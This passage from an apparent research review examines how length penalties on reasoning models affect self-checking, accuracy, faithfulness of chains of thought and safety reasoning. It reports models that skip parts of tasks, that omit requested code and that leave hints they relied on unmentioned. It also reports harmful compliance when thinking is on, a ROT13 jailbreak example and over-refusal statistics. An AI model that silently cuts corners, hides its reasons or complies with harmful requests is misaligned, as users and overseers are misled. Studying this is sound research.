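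However, the MMLU result covers only responses that followed a hint. A model that goes back and forth between its own answer and the hinted one may write "wait" for reasons that have little to do with checking its work. The result is good evidence that the penalty doesn't delete the word everywhere, but weak evidence about how the model checks a calculation.

### Penalising the words themselves

JetBrains's penalty on reflective words, described earlier, cut them from 7.3 to 0.6 per mathematics rollout in the version of Mellum 2 that answers directly. The penalty also cut their frequency from 0.75 to 0.21 per 1,000 characters (Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues, 2026, *Mellum 2 Technical Report*).

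The two pairs of figures imply average responses of roughly 9,700 characters without the penalty and 2,900 with it. The number of reflective words fell by a factor of about 12, which is the product of a 3.4-fold drop in response length and a 3.6-fold drop in how often those words appeared in the same amount of text.

The penalty applied only to correct rollouts, so one that repaired an error after several "waits" still earned more reward than a wrong one, but less than one that got the answer right straight away. This incentive is similar to that of a length penalty, except that the penalty depends on the use of words like "wait" instead of the number of tokens.

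The result is weak evidence of how much the model still checked, because the reward counted these exact words and the model could raise its score by leaving them out while keeping the check. In the invented example of the hall with 24 rows of seats, the check began "Wait, let me redo 24 × 7". A model could instead write "20 × 7 + 4 × 7 = 168" and catch the same mistake without using any of the counted words.

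Word counts can also overstate how much a model checks its work, because they give every "wait" the same weight. Kojic and colleagues print part of a rollout from the run without the penalty, in which "wait" appears every few words. One "wait" comes before a suggestion to look online, and another before a vague worry about a missed case. Others introduce real tests, such as whether a number of a certain form has the required 15 divisors.

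Words such as "wait" are a fair sign of change in a model's checking when the same model answers the same problems before and after training, the count is adjusted for response length, and the reward doesn't target those words. Even then, a drop shows only that the model wrote fewer passages in a recognisable style. Comparisons between different models are much less reliable, because Kou and colleagues found that models can improve without the word "wait".

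A count of backtracks also doesn't show how much checking the problem needed. Khullar and Panda, in *Reasoning Models Reason Inefficiently*, found that backtracking can help a model reach the right answer but doesn't faithfully reflect the minimum computation the task requires. A trace can often be compressed or reorganised. A model that drops from 19 backtracks to 6 may have lost 13 useful corrections, or it may have stopped trying approaches that it then had to abandon.

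### Sorting the text by what it does

Yi, Wang and Li (2025) took a more direct approach in *ShorterBetter*, sorting each sentence by its function. They started with a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, which Arora and Zanette also used as the starting point for their larger model, and trained it on about 40,000 mathematics problems.

Yi and colleagues' reward gives 2 points for a correct answer and subtracts 0.001 for each token of difference between the response's length and that of the shortest correct response in its group. If every response in the group is wrong, the target is the group's average length instead. When they used the shortest response as the target for all-wrong groups, training collapsed within 100 steps, much as it did in Lee and colleagues' runs.

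The break-even point for a check has a different form under this rule because the penalty per token is fixed. Suppose the response without the check is already at the target length. A 500-token check then loses 0.5 points, a quarter of the value of a right answer, so it lowers the expected reward unless it raises accuracy by at least 25 percentage points. For a model that is already right 90% of the time, any check longer than 200 tokens lowers the expected reward, even if it corrects every remaining error.

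After training, the model's answers were 62% shorter on average across several mathematics tests. Yi and colleagues then used Gemini 2.5 Flash to sort each sentence of the old and new traces on the MATH benchmark into one of five categories, and calculated each category's share of the trace's tokens.

| Category | What it covers | Change in share of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Pivotal reasoning | Steps that correspond to a part of the final solution | +15.6 |
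| Productive elaboration and calculation | Working or planning that supports those steps | +6.8 |
| Verification and self-correction | Checks and corrections of earlier results | −14.1 |
| Non-substantive statements | Filler, redundant comments and trivial rephrasing | −4.8 |
| Exploring alternatives | Attempts at other approaches or methods | −3.9 |

Yi and colleagues give these changes as percentages, but the changes sum to almost zero, so they must be percentage points of the whole trace. The share for checking fell while the traces got shorter, so checking lost a larger fraction of its tokens than the trace as a whole did. This is the clearest evidence that brevity training cuts checks disproportionately, and it doesn't depend on any list of words.

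Checking also lost about three times as many points as filler did. A category that starts larger can lose more points, so this doesn't prove that training removed checks more readily than filler. But much of the removed text was used to check earlier work, and only a modest part was filler.

A single language model assigned the labels, and Yi and colleagues themselves call for more rigorous measures of reasoning structure. The category for checking also combines confirmations and corrections, which affect the reward very differently. Confirming a right result only adds penalized tokens, whereas correcting a wrong one can save the whole reward. The break-even calculation predicts that training will mostly remove checks on problems where the first attempt is usually right, but this can't be tested with a single figure that covers both confirmations and corrections.

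A second measurement by Yi and colleagues comes closer to measuring checking. They had the judge find where each trace first stated the right answer, then calculated the share of the trace that came after that point. This share fell by 15% to 20% on four mathematics tests. On a conference poster, they interpret the drop as a reduction in redundant self-verification.

The interpretation is reasonable for the traces examined, but the choice of traces makes it almost inevitable. The sample included only questions that both the original and the shortened model answered correctly. On those questions, anything the original model wrote after first stating the right answer was unnecessary in hindsight. The sample excluded any question that the shortened model got wrong because it skipped a check.

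## What fewer checks do to accuracy and thoroughness

### How often a check changes the answer

Researchers need a sample that includes a model's mistakes to measure what it loses when it stops checking. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) collected 3,427 rollouts from each of eight reasoning models on five mathematics tests, including rollouts with wrong answers. A language model marked every line in each trace that proposed an answer to the whole problem, and human annotators accepted about 94% of a sample of 426 marks. The study counted the text between one marked answer and the next as a reflection.

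More than 90% of reflections left the answer as it was. Mostly fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one.

The second figure makes checks look almost worthless because most first answers were already right and left nothing to correct. Kang and colleagues also report the accuracy of the first and final answers. The table gives these for Qwen3-8B, along with the share of wrong first answers that the later text corrected, after subtracting any right answers it changed to wrong ones.

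| Test | First answer right | Final answer right | Errors repaired | Tokens before first answer | Tokens after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 92.2% | 97.4% | 67% | 2,522 | 2,345 |
| Olympiad Bench | 72.7% | 80.3% | 28% | 7,492 | 3,326 |
| AMC | 91.6% | 92.8% | 14% | 6,597 | 3,472 |
| AIME 2025 | 67.9% | 70.8% | 9% | 12,254 | 3,705 |
| AIME 2024 | 81.7% | 82.1% | 2% | 10,723 | 3,676 |

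On MATH-500, the model gave an average of 6.94 answers per rollout, or about 594 reflections per 100 rollouts if each answer after the first counts as one. Raising the number of correct answers per 100 rollouts from 92.2 to 97.4 takes about five corrections, which is 0.9% of those reflections. A model can therefore fix two-thirds of its errors even when fewer than 2% of its reflections correct an answer.

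The two-thirds figure is probably too high. The annotators rejected about 6% of the marking model's marks. If the model marked an intermediate number as the first answer, the real answer later would look like a correction. Only 7.8% of first answers on MATH-500 were wrong, so a few such errors would noticeably raise the figure.

A more direct test is to stop the model at its first answer. When Kang and colleagues did this to Qwen3-8B, using a small detector to spot the answer, accuracy fell by 3.0 points on MATH-500, 4.2 on AIME 2024 and 5.8 on AIME 2025. Across the five tests, accuracy fell by an average of 3.8 points and token use fell by 29.9%. They then added a second small model that read only the question and predicted whether a correction was likely. If it was, the main model could continue to its third answer. With this addition, accuracy fell by 2.9 points and token use by 24.5%.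 Under stricter settings, accuracy fell by one point and token use by 12.0%.

A typical length penalty would remove the text a model writes after its first answer. Qwen3-8B wrote an average of 3,305 tokens after its first answer, which raised its accuracy by 3.5 percentage points. If the shortest correct response stops at the first answer, Yi and colleagues' reward deducts about 3.3 points for the later text, more than the 2 points it gives for a correct answer. The accuracy gain adds back an average of 0.07 points.

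### Checks on intermediate results

Kang and colleagues' method covers only the text that follows a complete answer. Models also check intermediate results, for example by recomputing a product halfway through a solution. In *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026), Long, Jiang and colleagues looked for these checks in traces from four models, using GPT-5 to label each step. Comments on the model's own reasoning often made up about a third of the steps or more. In Qwen3-8B's traces, 40–58% of those comments rechecked an earlier result, and most of the rest changed the approach. About 85–95% of the rechecks found nothing wrong.

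Long and colleagues then interrupted the checks while the models were working. When a classifier detected a sentence that opens a check, a program inserted a sentence stating that the result needed no further checking. In one version, the program interrupted every check detected. In the other, it searched 10,000 earlier checks by the same model for the 30 most similar, and interrupted only if more than 80% of those had been unnecessary.

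| Model | Accuracy, no interruption | Every detected check interrupted | Only checks judged unnecessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 81.0% | 79.6% (11.4% fewer tokens) | 81.4% (8.6% fewer) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 66.7% | 64.2% (11.0% fewer) | 65.8% (7.8% fewer) |
| QwQ-32B | 82.9% | 81.2% (12.7% fewer) | 83.5% (8.9% fewer) |

Interrupting every check lowered accuracy by 1.4 to 2.5 points. Interrupting only selected checks lowered it little or not at all, but the gains of about half a point are too small to count as improvements. QwQ-32B gained 4.2 points on AIME 2024 and lost 2.9 on AIME 2025, but each test has only 30 problems. The abstract reports a saving of up to 20.3% for the selective method, but in the results that figure comes from interrupting every check on MATH-500. The selective method saved at most 16.8%.

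Losing every check would probably do more harm than these figures suggest. The inserted sentence sometimes failed, and the model restarted the same check. The program also ignored the three steps after each interruption, so some checks went ahead. About 30% of the checks in the store had found an error or changed a result, compared with 5–15% in the first analysis. The gap could be because the store drew on a different set of problems and Long and colleagues discarded unclear cases from it, but the share of useful checks evidently varies with the sample.

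The selective method works because it uses a record of which kinds of check found errors in the past. A length penalty is based only on the length of the response and whether the final answer was right, so the model has to learn from those two signals which checks to keep.

### Why idle checks can still be useful in training

Models trained on traces full of checks do better, which is odd if checks rarely change an answer. Kang and colleagues looked into this by fine-tuning two ordinary models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on traces cut to different lengths. They started with traces that ended correctly and stated the right answer more than six times. They cut each one after the first statement of an answer, after the second, and so on up to the sixth, then had the model that wrote the trace add a final answer.

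Every training set contained 28 million tokens. The traces cut after one answer were shorter, so that set covered 6,754 problems, compared with 3,405 for the set cut after six. The six-answer set still produced more accurate models. With traces from Qwen3-8B, it raised average accuracy by 4.05 points over the one-answer set, with 3.75 points coming from more correct first answers and only 0.3 from later corrections. With traces from DeepSeek-R1, the gain was 3.8 points, including 2.65 from first answers.

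The better models also copied the checking behavior. They wrote an average of 5,636 more tokens after their first answer, but that text accounted for very little of the improvement.

Training on checks that had caught an error had no clear advantage over training on checks that hadn't. In another experiment, Kang and colleagues varied the share of problems whose trace contained a real correction from 0% to 100%. Each model's accuracy stayed within 1.7 points. After a wrong answer, the chance that the next answer would be right stayed between about 4% and 6%, so training on successful corrections didn't teach the models to correct themselves.

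Kang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared two models before and after reinforcement learning. In the 7-billion-parameter model, better first answers added 7.7 points and reflection added 0.1. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the figures were 4.6 and 0.3.

Kang and colleagues suggest that a trace with several answers shows the model several ways of solving the same problem. Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning*, found a related effect where this explanation doesn't apply. They trained tiny models (1 to 16 million parameters) to multiply whole numbers and solve Sudoku puzzles, and some of the models also learned to label each proposed step right or wrong. The labels contained no alternative solutions, and the worked examples were the same with or without the labels.

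When Yu and colleagues then switched the checking off, the two smaller models multiplied much better if they had learned to check. The researchers think that learning to judge a step improves the internal representations that the model also uses to produce steps. The benefit depended on matching the checking task to the model, since a single right-or-wrong label did not help the largest model and a more detailed set of labels did not help the smallest. They also warn that nobody has shown that the result holds for large language models.

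This suggests that penalising length too early could prevent a model from learning to give better first answers, if it never sees or writes the checks. A model that has already learned from long traces may keep its better first answers when it stops checking. Neither experiment tested this with a length penalty.

Yu and colleagues also show how pressure to shorten reasoning can make a checker worse. In their simplified model of reasoning, a problem takes a fixed number of steps, and the model retries any step it rejects. With unlimited attempts, any checker that is better than guessing improves accuracy. When attempts are limited, each correct step that the checker rejects uses one up. The invented figures below are for a ten-step problem in which the model gets 90% of steps right.

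| Checker | Right steps rejected | Wrong steps rejected | Average attempts for a right answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (none) | (none) | 10.0 | 35% |
| Strict | 10% | 80% | 12.0 | 78% |
| Lenient | 0% | 20% | 10.2 | 43% |

The strict checker more than doubles accuracy even though only 8% of its verdicts catch a real error, because one wrong step makes the whole solution wrong. The lenient checker uses almost two fewer attempts but loses most of that accuracy gain.

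When Yu and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to their multiplication models, the models became more lenient in checking their steps, rejecting fewer right ones and accepting more wrong ones. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the limit on attempts during training, which made rejecting right steps wasteful. They also point out that becoming more lenient requires only a small change to the model, whereas learning to spot errors is hard. These runs had no length penalty, but one would add to the pressure toward leniency.

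### Where accuracy starts to fall

Interrupting a model is harsher than training it to be brief, because a trained model can adapt. Even so, Arora and Zanette's strongest length penalty lowered accuracy a lot. The table compares their larger model after training with α = 0.4 and after the same training without a penalty.

| Test | Average tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1,350 → 106 | 93.6% → 82.3% |
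| MATH-500 | 3,300 → 1,700 | 92.7% → 83.3% |
| AIME 2024 | 11,700 → 9,800 | 53.7% → 51.3% |

Accuracy fell most, by 11.3 points, on the easiest test, where the penalty had also removed the largest share of the text. The smaller model's losses followed the same order, at 16.9 points on GSM8K, 12.3 on MATH-500 and 3.4 on AIME. This fits the break-even calculation, under which the penalty removes checks mainly on problems the model usually gets right.

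Fewer checks may not explain the whole drop in accuracy. A 106-token response has little room even for the steps needed to solve a school word problem, so the model had probably cut some of those too. A milder penalty did much less harm. With α at 0.05, responses on GSM8K were 30% shorter than without a penalty, and accuracy was 0.9 points lower.

These results come from one method and a short training run. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, trained many versions of three small models and varied the strength of the penalty. On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, they compared two kinds of training without a penalty and three ways of favouring short responses. One was Arora and Zanette's reward. The second, adaptive length penalty (ALP), uses this reward:

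R = correct − β × length × max(a, 1/G)

Here a is the share of the model's rollouts that solve the problem, G is the number of rollouts (16 in these experiments), and β sets the strength of the penalty. With β at 0.0001, a 4,000-token response loses 0.4 on a problem the model always solves, but only 0.05 on one it solves in 2 of 16 attempts. The third method, DRPO, gives short correct responses more weight but never discourages a correct response for being long. For the other two models, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B-Base, Nohara and colleagues compared ALP with training without a penalty.

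In many cases, accuracy rose with response length up to a point and then levelled off or fell. With the DeepSeek model, this happened on all four mathematics tests under all three methods, and also on programming tests. The clearest example was Qwen3-4B-Base on AIME 2024, where the best penalised version scored 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens per response, and the version without a penalty scored 19.5% with more than 12,000. The difference is about one and a half of the test's 30 problems, though each score averages 64 attempts at every problem.

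A moderate penalty can therefore raise accuracy, but the best length varied by model and test. Qwen3-1.7B did about as well without a penalty as with the best one, or slightly better. On AIME 2025, the hardest test, both Qwen models kept improving with length over the whole range. From the shortest version to the longest, accuracy rose from 27.4% to 35.6% for Qwen3-1.7B and from 13.3% to 21.5% for Qwen3-4B-Base.

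Nohara and colleagues also tested two simpler explanations. The first was that strongly penalised models do badly because they produce less text in training and so have less to learn from. These models still did worse when every version received the same 576 hours of processor time, which gave the terser ones more training steps. The second was that long responses fail because they exceed the test's length limit. Doubling that limit to 64,000 tokens did not change the pattern.

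To see what goes wrong at the shortest and longest lengths, Nohara and colleagues looked at a model's answers over many attempts at the same problem. They measured ordinary accuracy and how often the most common answer was right. The second measure usually kept rising with length, even where ordinary accuracy had stopped improving. An invented problem whose right answer is 15 shows how the two measures can diverge over 64 attempts.

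| | Short-reasoning model | Long-reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts answering 15 | 24 | 22 |
| Attempts giving the most common wrong answer | 40 | 9 |
| Attempts giving other wrong answers | 0 | 33 |
| Ordinary accuracy | 37.5% | 34.4% |
| Most common answer | Wrong | Right |

The long-reasoning model is slightly less accurate on any one attempt, but its errors are scattered, so a user could get the right answer by taking the most common of several answers. This doesn't work with the short-reasoning model, which makes the same mistake most of the time. A developer who judges a length penalty only by average accuracy on single attempts would miss this loss.

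The study measured length but did not count checks, so it cannot show how much of the loss at short lengths comes from missing checks rather than missing solution steps.

### Shortcuts that mathematics scores miss

Mathematics tests are graded only on the final answer. Many other tasks require the model to go through all of the material, and a model that has learned to be brief may skip some of it. The two researchers who applied Arora and Zanette's reward to Qwen3-4B looked for this kind of shortcut. Accuracy on AIME 2025 held up during their training runs, so there was no sign of a problem in the mathematics scores.

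In one test, the model received a text of about 2,500 tokens containing a single misspelling, "independant", and had to count the spelling errors. The original model checked the text word by word and was right in 94 of 100 attempts. After 100 training steps with α at 0.4, the model was right in 84. In eight of the 16 failures, it set out to check paragraph by paragraph and then reported no errors. That approach accounts for most of the drop in accuracy, since the other eight failures are close to the original model's six.

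The difference is about 2.3 standard errors, which would be unusual by chance but not extraordinary, and it comes from one text with one misspelling. The comparison was with the model before any reinforcement learning, so it doesn't separate the penalty's effect from that of training in general. How the model failed is more informative than the size of the drop. It chose a quicker method before reading the text, rather than starting a careful search and giving up early. It could still use the better method, and returned to checking each word when the researchers told it to go step by step.

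This is an example of effort-minimising reasoning, in which a model does only part of a task or relies on a rule of thumb instead of analysing it carefully. In mathematics, the penalty had rewarded the model for choosing the shorter of two methods that both gave the right answer. On the spelling task, the shorter method usually looks just as good because most paragraphs contain no errors.

The second test was a programming task. The model received the code of a class, which groups related functions called methods. It had to turn one method into a standalone function, update any code that used it, and return the complete result. The researchers compared the original model, a version trained without a penalty, and their most compressed version, trained with α at 0.4 and then 0.6. Each attempted every task 50 times.

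On two of the tasks, the compressed version did much worse. It wrote the new function correctly and began copying out the class, but often stopped where the old method had been, leaving out everything after that point.

None of the missing methods needed changes. The researchers therefore rearranged the code so that a later method needed an update, and the model's performance recovered completely. They conclude that the model was still doing the essential part of the job and omitting only text the user already had.

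That fairly describes the model's priorities, but the instructions asked for the full working code. A user who replaced the old file with the model's version would lose those methods, and any program that relied on them would break. The researchers also had another language model read the chains of thought, and it could not tell which responses would be incomplete.

The cause may have little to do with checking. The penalty in these runs counted tokens in the final answer as well as the chain of thought, so copying out unchanged code resembled text that training had penalized. A penalty applied only to the reasoning might not produce this failure.

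Ordinary conversation showed no comparable decline. The researchers had a language model compare the penalised version's answers to 100 real user requests with those of a version trained without a penalty. It found similar rates of confident false statements, confused argument, hostile tone, and too much or too little information. The comparison covered only single requests and not the reasoning, but it suggests that the shortcuts are specific to tasks where a complete answer requires a lot of text.

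### Whether the shorter text still states what drove the answer

Developers also read chains of thought to find out why a model gave an answer, and a model rewarded for writing less might leave the reason out. Researchers often test for this by asking a multiple-choice question twice and adding a hint the second time, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A." If the model switches to A, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether its chain of thought cites the hint as a reason.

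Arora and Zanette found that their trained models acknowledged hints less often as the length penalty increased. The two researchers who trained Qwen3-4B found the opposite, even though some of the models they tested were ones Arora and Zanette had published. The Qwen3-4B researchers think the results differ mainly because the two studies counted different things.

Arora and Zanette searched the trace for keywords such as "Stanford" and "professor". The later study had a language model judge whether the trace presented the hint as a reason for the answer. If a model writes "the professor thinks it is A, but I should work this out myself" and still answers A, the keyword search counts the trace as open about the hint because it contains "professor", but the language model judge does not because the trace never gives the hint as a reason.

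With invented numbers, both results can be true of the same model.

| Of 100 answers that switched to the hinted option | Before the penalty | After the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Trace gives the hint as a reason | 15 | 30 |
| Trace mentions the hint but sets it aside | 45 | 15 |
| Trace does not mention the hint | 40 | 55 |
| Acknowledged, by keyword | 60 | 45 |
| Acknowledged, by judged reliance | 15 | 30 |

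The rate of mentions also varied considerably with whether the hint came at the start, middle or end of the prompt, and the later researchers had to try several positions to reproduce the earlier figures. Once they had done so and counted mentions, their results agreed with Arora and Zanette's within the margin of error for all but one of the trained models, so the original finding holds up under its own method. For most of their own tests, the later researchers put the hint in the middle of the question, which is more common in the literature and made the models switch most often.

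They found the rise in stated reliance in three models: Qwen3-4B, NVIDIA's Nemotron-Nano-8B and Arora and Zanette's larger model. The more a penalty had shortened a model's reasoning on MATH-500, the more often the model gave the hint as its reason on the multiple-choice questions. Stated reliance was already more common in shorter traces before training, so the researchers tested whether the shift towards short traces could explain the rise. They took the original Qwen3-4B's rate of stated reliance at each length and applied it to the mix of lengths that the most heavily penalised version produced. This accounted for about 41% of the rise. They have no firm explanation for the other 59%.

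Judged reliance is a better measure than keyword counts of whether a trace gives the real reason for an answer, because a passing mention of a hint can mislead a reader as easily as no mention. Keyword counts are still useful for finding answers that a hint might have influenced, since a reader can investigate any trace that mentions the hint, even one that claims to set it aside. In the invented example, the reader would have fewer such traces to investigate after the penalty.

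Both measures cover only answers that switched to the hinted option, and training can change which questions produce a switch. The researchers therefore asked each model directly whether the hint had been a significant factor, using both a positive and a negative form of the question to cancel out any tendency to answer yes. When its trace had mentioned the hint, the penalised model reported using it more often than the original model did. It also did so more often than the original when given the original model's trace in place of its own, so the difference does not come only from the content of the shorter traces.

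## Safety reasoning before an answer, and whether it decides the answer

Shorter reasoning can weaken a model's safety only if the reasoning affects what the model decides. Researchers tested this in mathematics by stopping a model at its first answer and measuring how much accuracy it lost. In similar experiments on safety, more reasoning makes some models refuse harmful requests more often and others less often.

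### How deliberative alignment works

OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment in December 2024 and used it to train o1. Earlier methods used written safety rules only to label training examples, so the model had to infer the rules from the labels. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) attributes safety failures partly to this indirect learning and partly to ordinary models having to respond instantly, without reasoning through borderline cases.

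OpenAI first trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data. It then takes prompts sorted by type of risk, adds the rules for each prompt's type to the model's instructions, and has the model respond. The model refers to these rules in its chain of thought. A scoring model that can also read the rules filters the results.

Next, OpenAI deletes the rules from the instructions and fine-tunes the model on the request, the chain of thought and the answer. To reproduce that chain of thought, the model has to recall rules that are no longer in its instructions. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own reasoning and answers, and the scoring model supplies a reward based on the rules. People write the rules but don't have to write or label the responses.

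The phone-tracking question from earlier would go through these stages as follows.

| Stage | What the model receives | What it writes |
|---|---|---|
| Making examples | The surveillance rules and the user's question | Reasoning that cites the rules, then an answer |
| Fine-tuning | The question only | The same reasoning and answer, which it learns to reproduce |
| Reinforcement learning | The question only | Its own reasoning and answer, which the scoring model grades |

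A developer could instead put the full rules in every prompt. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, point out that this makes prompts long and responses slow, and that the model may still miss the rule that applies. Deliberative alignment moves the rules from the prompt to the chain of thought, where a length penalty discourages the model from writing them out.

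A length penalty can discourage policy recall in much the same way as it can discourage self-checking. If a correct refusal earns the same score whether or not the model recalls the rule, a length penalty in the last stage of training favours the refusal that leaves the rule out.

In an example o1 trace that OpenAI published, a user encoded a question with ROT13, a cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places, and told the model to answer without printing the decoded text. The user was asking for an untraceable way to pay for something, so that the police could not find them. The model decoded the question, concluded that the user was trying to trick it, went through the rule against helping people break the law, and refused. Nothing in the encoded text looked harmful, so the model had to do some reasoning before it could judge the request.

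OpenAI compared o1 with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the leading models of the time, and reported that o1 was both better at refusing jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to break its rules, and more willing to answer harmless requests. Refusing more often can't explain both improvements. But the four models differed in much more than their safety reasoning, so the comparison doesn't show how much the reasoning contributed. The blogger thezvi, in *On Deliberative Alignment*, added that the tests used jailbreaks designed for models that don't reason about rules.

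### An open version

OpenAI did not release its training data. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *STAR-1*, built a public dataset on the same principle. They gathered 529,816 harmful requests from 18 sources and removed near-duplicates, which left 40,961. They wrote a policy for each of eight categories, such as self-harm, privacy and criminal behaviour. Each policy had an objective and rules for how to respond. GPT-4o sorted the requests into the categories, and DeepSeek-R1, given the matching policy, wrote the reasoning and answers.

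GPT-4o then graded every example on whether the reasoning and answer were safe, whether they used only the relevant rules, and whether the reasoning was sound and matched the answer. Only 2,368 examples got full marks on all three. Wang and colleagues cut these to 1,000 while keeping a balance of categories and sources.

They fine-tuned five models distilled from R1 on the 1,000 examples, without the reinforcement learning stage. Across four safety tests, the average share of safe responses rose by 40.0 percentage points. Accuracy on mathematics, science, programming and general knowledge fell by 1.1 points on average.

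Wang and colleagues then repeated the training with the reasoning text removed, so that each example went straight from the request to the answer. They did this with three reasoning models and three ordinary ones. The table gives the average share of safe responses.

| Model | Before | Trained with reasoning text | Trained on answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B (reasoning) | 35.8% | 90.3% | 54.1% |
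| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 45.4% | 93.3% | 79.2% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 55.7% | 94.6% | 89.5% |
| Qwen 1.5B Instruct (ordinary) | 81.6% | 94.1% | 94.9% |
| Qwen 7B Instruct (ordinary) | 80.7% | 93.8% | 97.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (ordinary) | 85.0% | 91.4% | 97.7% |

The reasoning text made a large difference to the smallest reasoning model and a modest one to the 8-billion-parameter model. This is good evidence that a reasoning model needs safety examples that include reasoning, but weaker evidence that deliberating improves the decision, because training on answers alone may have left the models' reasoning habits, including harmful ones, unchanged. The ordinary models did slightly better without the reasoning text and ended up safer than any of the reasoning models, so a high score on these tests doesn't require deliberation.

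Every STAR-1 training example starts from a harmful request, which could teach a model to refuse too much. Wang and colleagues saw signs of this on XSTest, a set of borderline requests, where two STAR-1 models scored an average of only 68.9% for avoiding wrongful refusals. Adding similar but harmless requests to the training data raised this average to 78.1% but lowered the share of safe responses on the main tests from 94.0% to 90.3%.

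Safety reasoning that doesn't cite rules seems to help less. An earlier paper, *SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), introduced a larger set of safety reasoning without explicit references to policies. When Wang and colleagues trained two models on 1,000 random examples from that set, the models scored 25.2 points lower on safety than the same models trained on STAR-1. About half of that gap probably came from STAR-1's strict filter, because models trained on lower-graded STAR-1 examples scored only 13.4 points higher than those trained on the SafeChain examples.

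The benefit may also depend on where the reasoning text came from. In *Beyond SFT*, Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025) trained two models on STAR-1 and scored their safety from 0 to 1 on a set of adversarial questions. The score rose by 0.39 for a model distilled from R1, but by only 0.02 for Granite-4.0-Tiny-Preview, an IBM model with a different architecture and a higher starting score. R1 generated the STAR-1 traces, and Jia and colleagues found that the traces were more predictable to the R1-derived model.

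### Results in favour of more reasoning

The cleanest way to test the effect of reasoning is to vary how much the same model reasons. *Trading inference-time compute for adversarial robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) found that more reasoning generally made OpenAI's o1 models harder to attack when the rules were clear, but results were mixed on misuse requests where the right decision was debatable. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) found that OpenAI's open gpt-oss models gave fewer unsafe responses at higher effort settings, though the gains diminished and some unsafe responses remained.

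These results fit OpenAI's explanation that deliberation helps because it gives a model room to work out what the user is really asking for and then apply a rule. Based on them, we would also expect a model trained to be brief to become less safe. However, both sets of results come from models made by OpenAI, which invented deliberative alignment. A model trained differently may use the extra tokens to plan its answer instead of considering the rules.

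### Results against it

In *When Thinking Backfires*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) sent harmful requests to four of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, both with the chain of thought switched on and with it switched off. GPT-4.1 graded each response on a five-point scale, and a grade of 3 or more counted as harmful.

| Model | Harmful compliance, thinking off | Harmful compliance, thinking on |
|---|---|---|
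| Qwen3-4B | 15.4% | 22.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 9.8% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.6% | 23.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7.4% | 14.1% |

With thinking on, every model complied more often, and the compliance rate of the 32-billion-parameter model tripled. Yan and colleagues read the traces and found that the models focused on completing the task. For example, a model would work out how to write a detailed tutorial and overlook that the subject was illegal. The same attention to detail helped on mathematics, where thinking raised accuracy in all four models.

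Yan and colleagues also examined Qwen3-4B's hidden representations, the lists of numbers the model computes at each token to encode what it has taken from the text so far. The representations of harmful and harmless requests were easy to tell apart with thinking on or off, so the model could evidently detect harm. With thinking off, the representations of refusals and compliant responses to harmful requests were also separable before the answer began, but with thinking on, they overlapped within the chain of thought. This suggests that the model recognised the harm and then lost the connection between harm and refusal while it reasoned, although the measurement averaged over many reasoning tokens, which could hide a clear signal at a few of them.

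The content of the reasoning also mattered. When Yan and colleagues inserted a sentence committing the model to minimal-effort reasoning, such as seeking a simple confirmation without reconsidering, harmful compliance across eight models was about 10% higher on average than when the sentence told the model to avoid such habits. So shortening a trace won't necessarily make a model safer, even if the model is safer with thinking off. If training for brevity leaves mostly quick confirmation of a first idea, it may remove the most useful part of the reasoning.

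Other researchers found the same difference between the two modes. In tests by Jia and colleagues, Qwen3-8B scored 0.90 on questions about deception when thinking was off and 0.71 when it was on. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested three models distilled from R1 and found that their safety was poor only when the chain of thought was on.

Chen and Zhang's team drew the opposite conclusion to OpenAI's and trained models to decide before they start reasoning. The researchers first trained a small classifier to predict which requests a safe model refuses, then used its predictions to adjust the reasoning model's internal representation of each request. They also trained the model to refuse harmful requests directly and to reason only about the rest. On StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful requests, harmful compliance in the 7-billion-parameter model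 fell from 66.0% to 5.4%. The method also adds new safety training, so the drop can't be attributed to timing alone. But the result does show that a reasoning model can reliably refuse these requests without first reasoning in writing.

Switching thinking off is only a rough test of shorter reasoning. Qwen3's developers trained it to work both with and without thinking, so the modes may differ in what the model learned as well as in how much it writes. In SafeChain, Jiang and colleagues compared the normal behaviour of 13 reasoning models with their behaviour when given no thinking, a short trace or an extended trace. All three changes could improve safety without further training.

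The short trace and the extended one did not have opposite effects, as they should have if safety simply rose or fell with length. Perhaps the normal trace often stops at a bad point, when the model has started on the task but has not yet considered the consequences. Or perhaps any change to the usual reasoning disrupts the model's tendency to comply.

### What a model has settled before it starts to reason

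In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) asked more directly whether the chain of thought decides the outcome. They tested four open models with 2,500 harmful prompts and up to 6,750 harmless ones. Most of the harmful prompts were disguised, because the models already refused nearly all the requests in some standard tests. Four classifiers judged whether each final answer was a refusal. When the experiment needed a yes-or-no label, an answer counted as a refusal only if at least three classifiers agreed that it was.

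The models differed greatly in how cautious they were.

| Model | Harmful compliance | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9% | 6.0% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6% | 21.2% |
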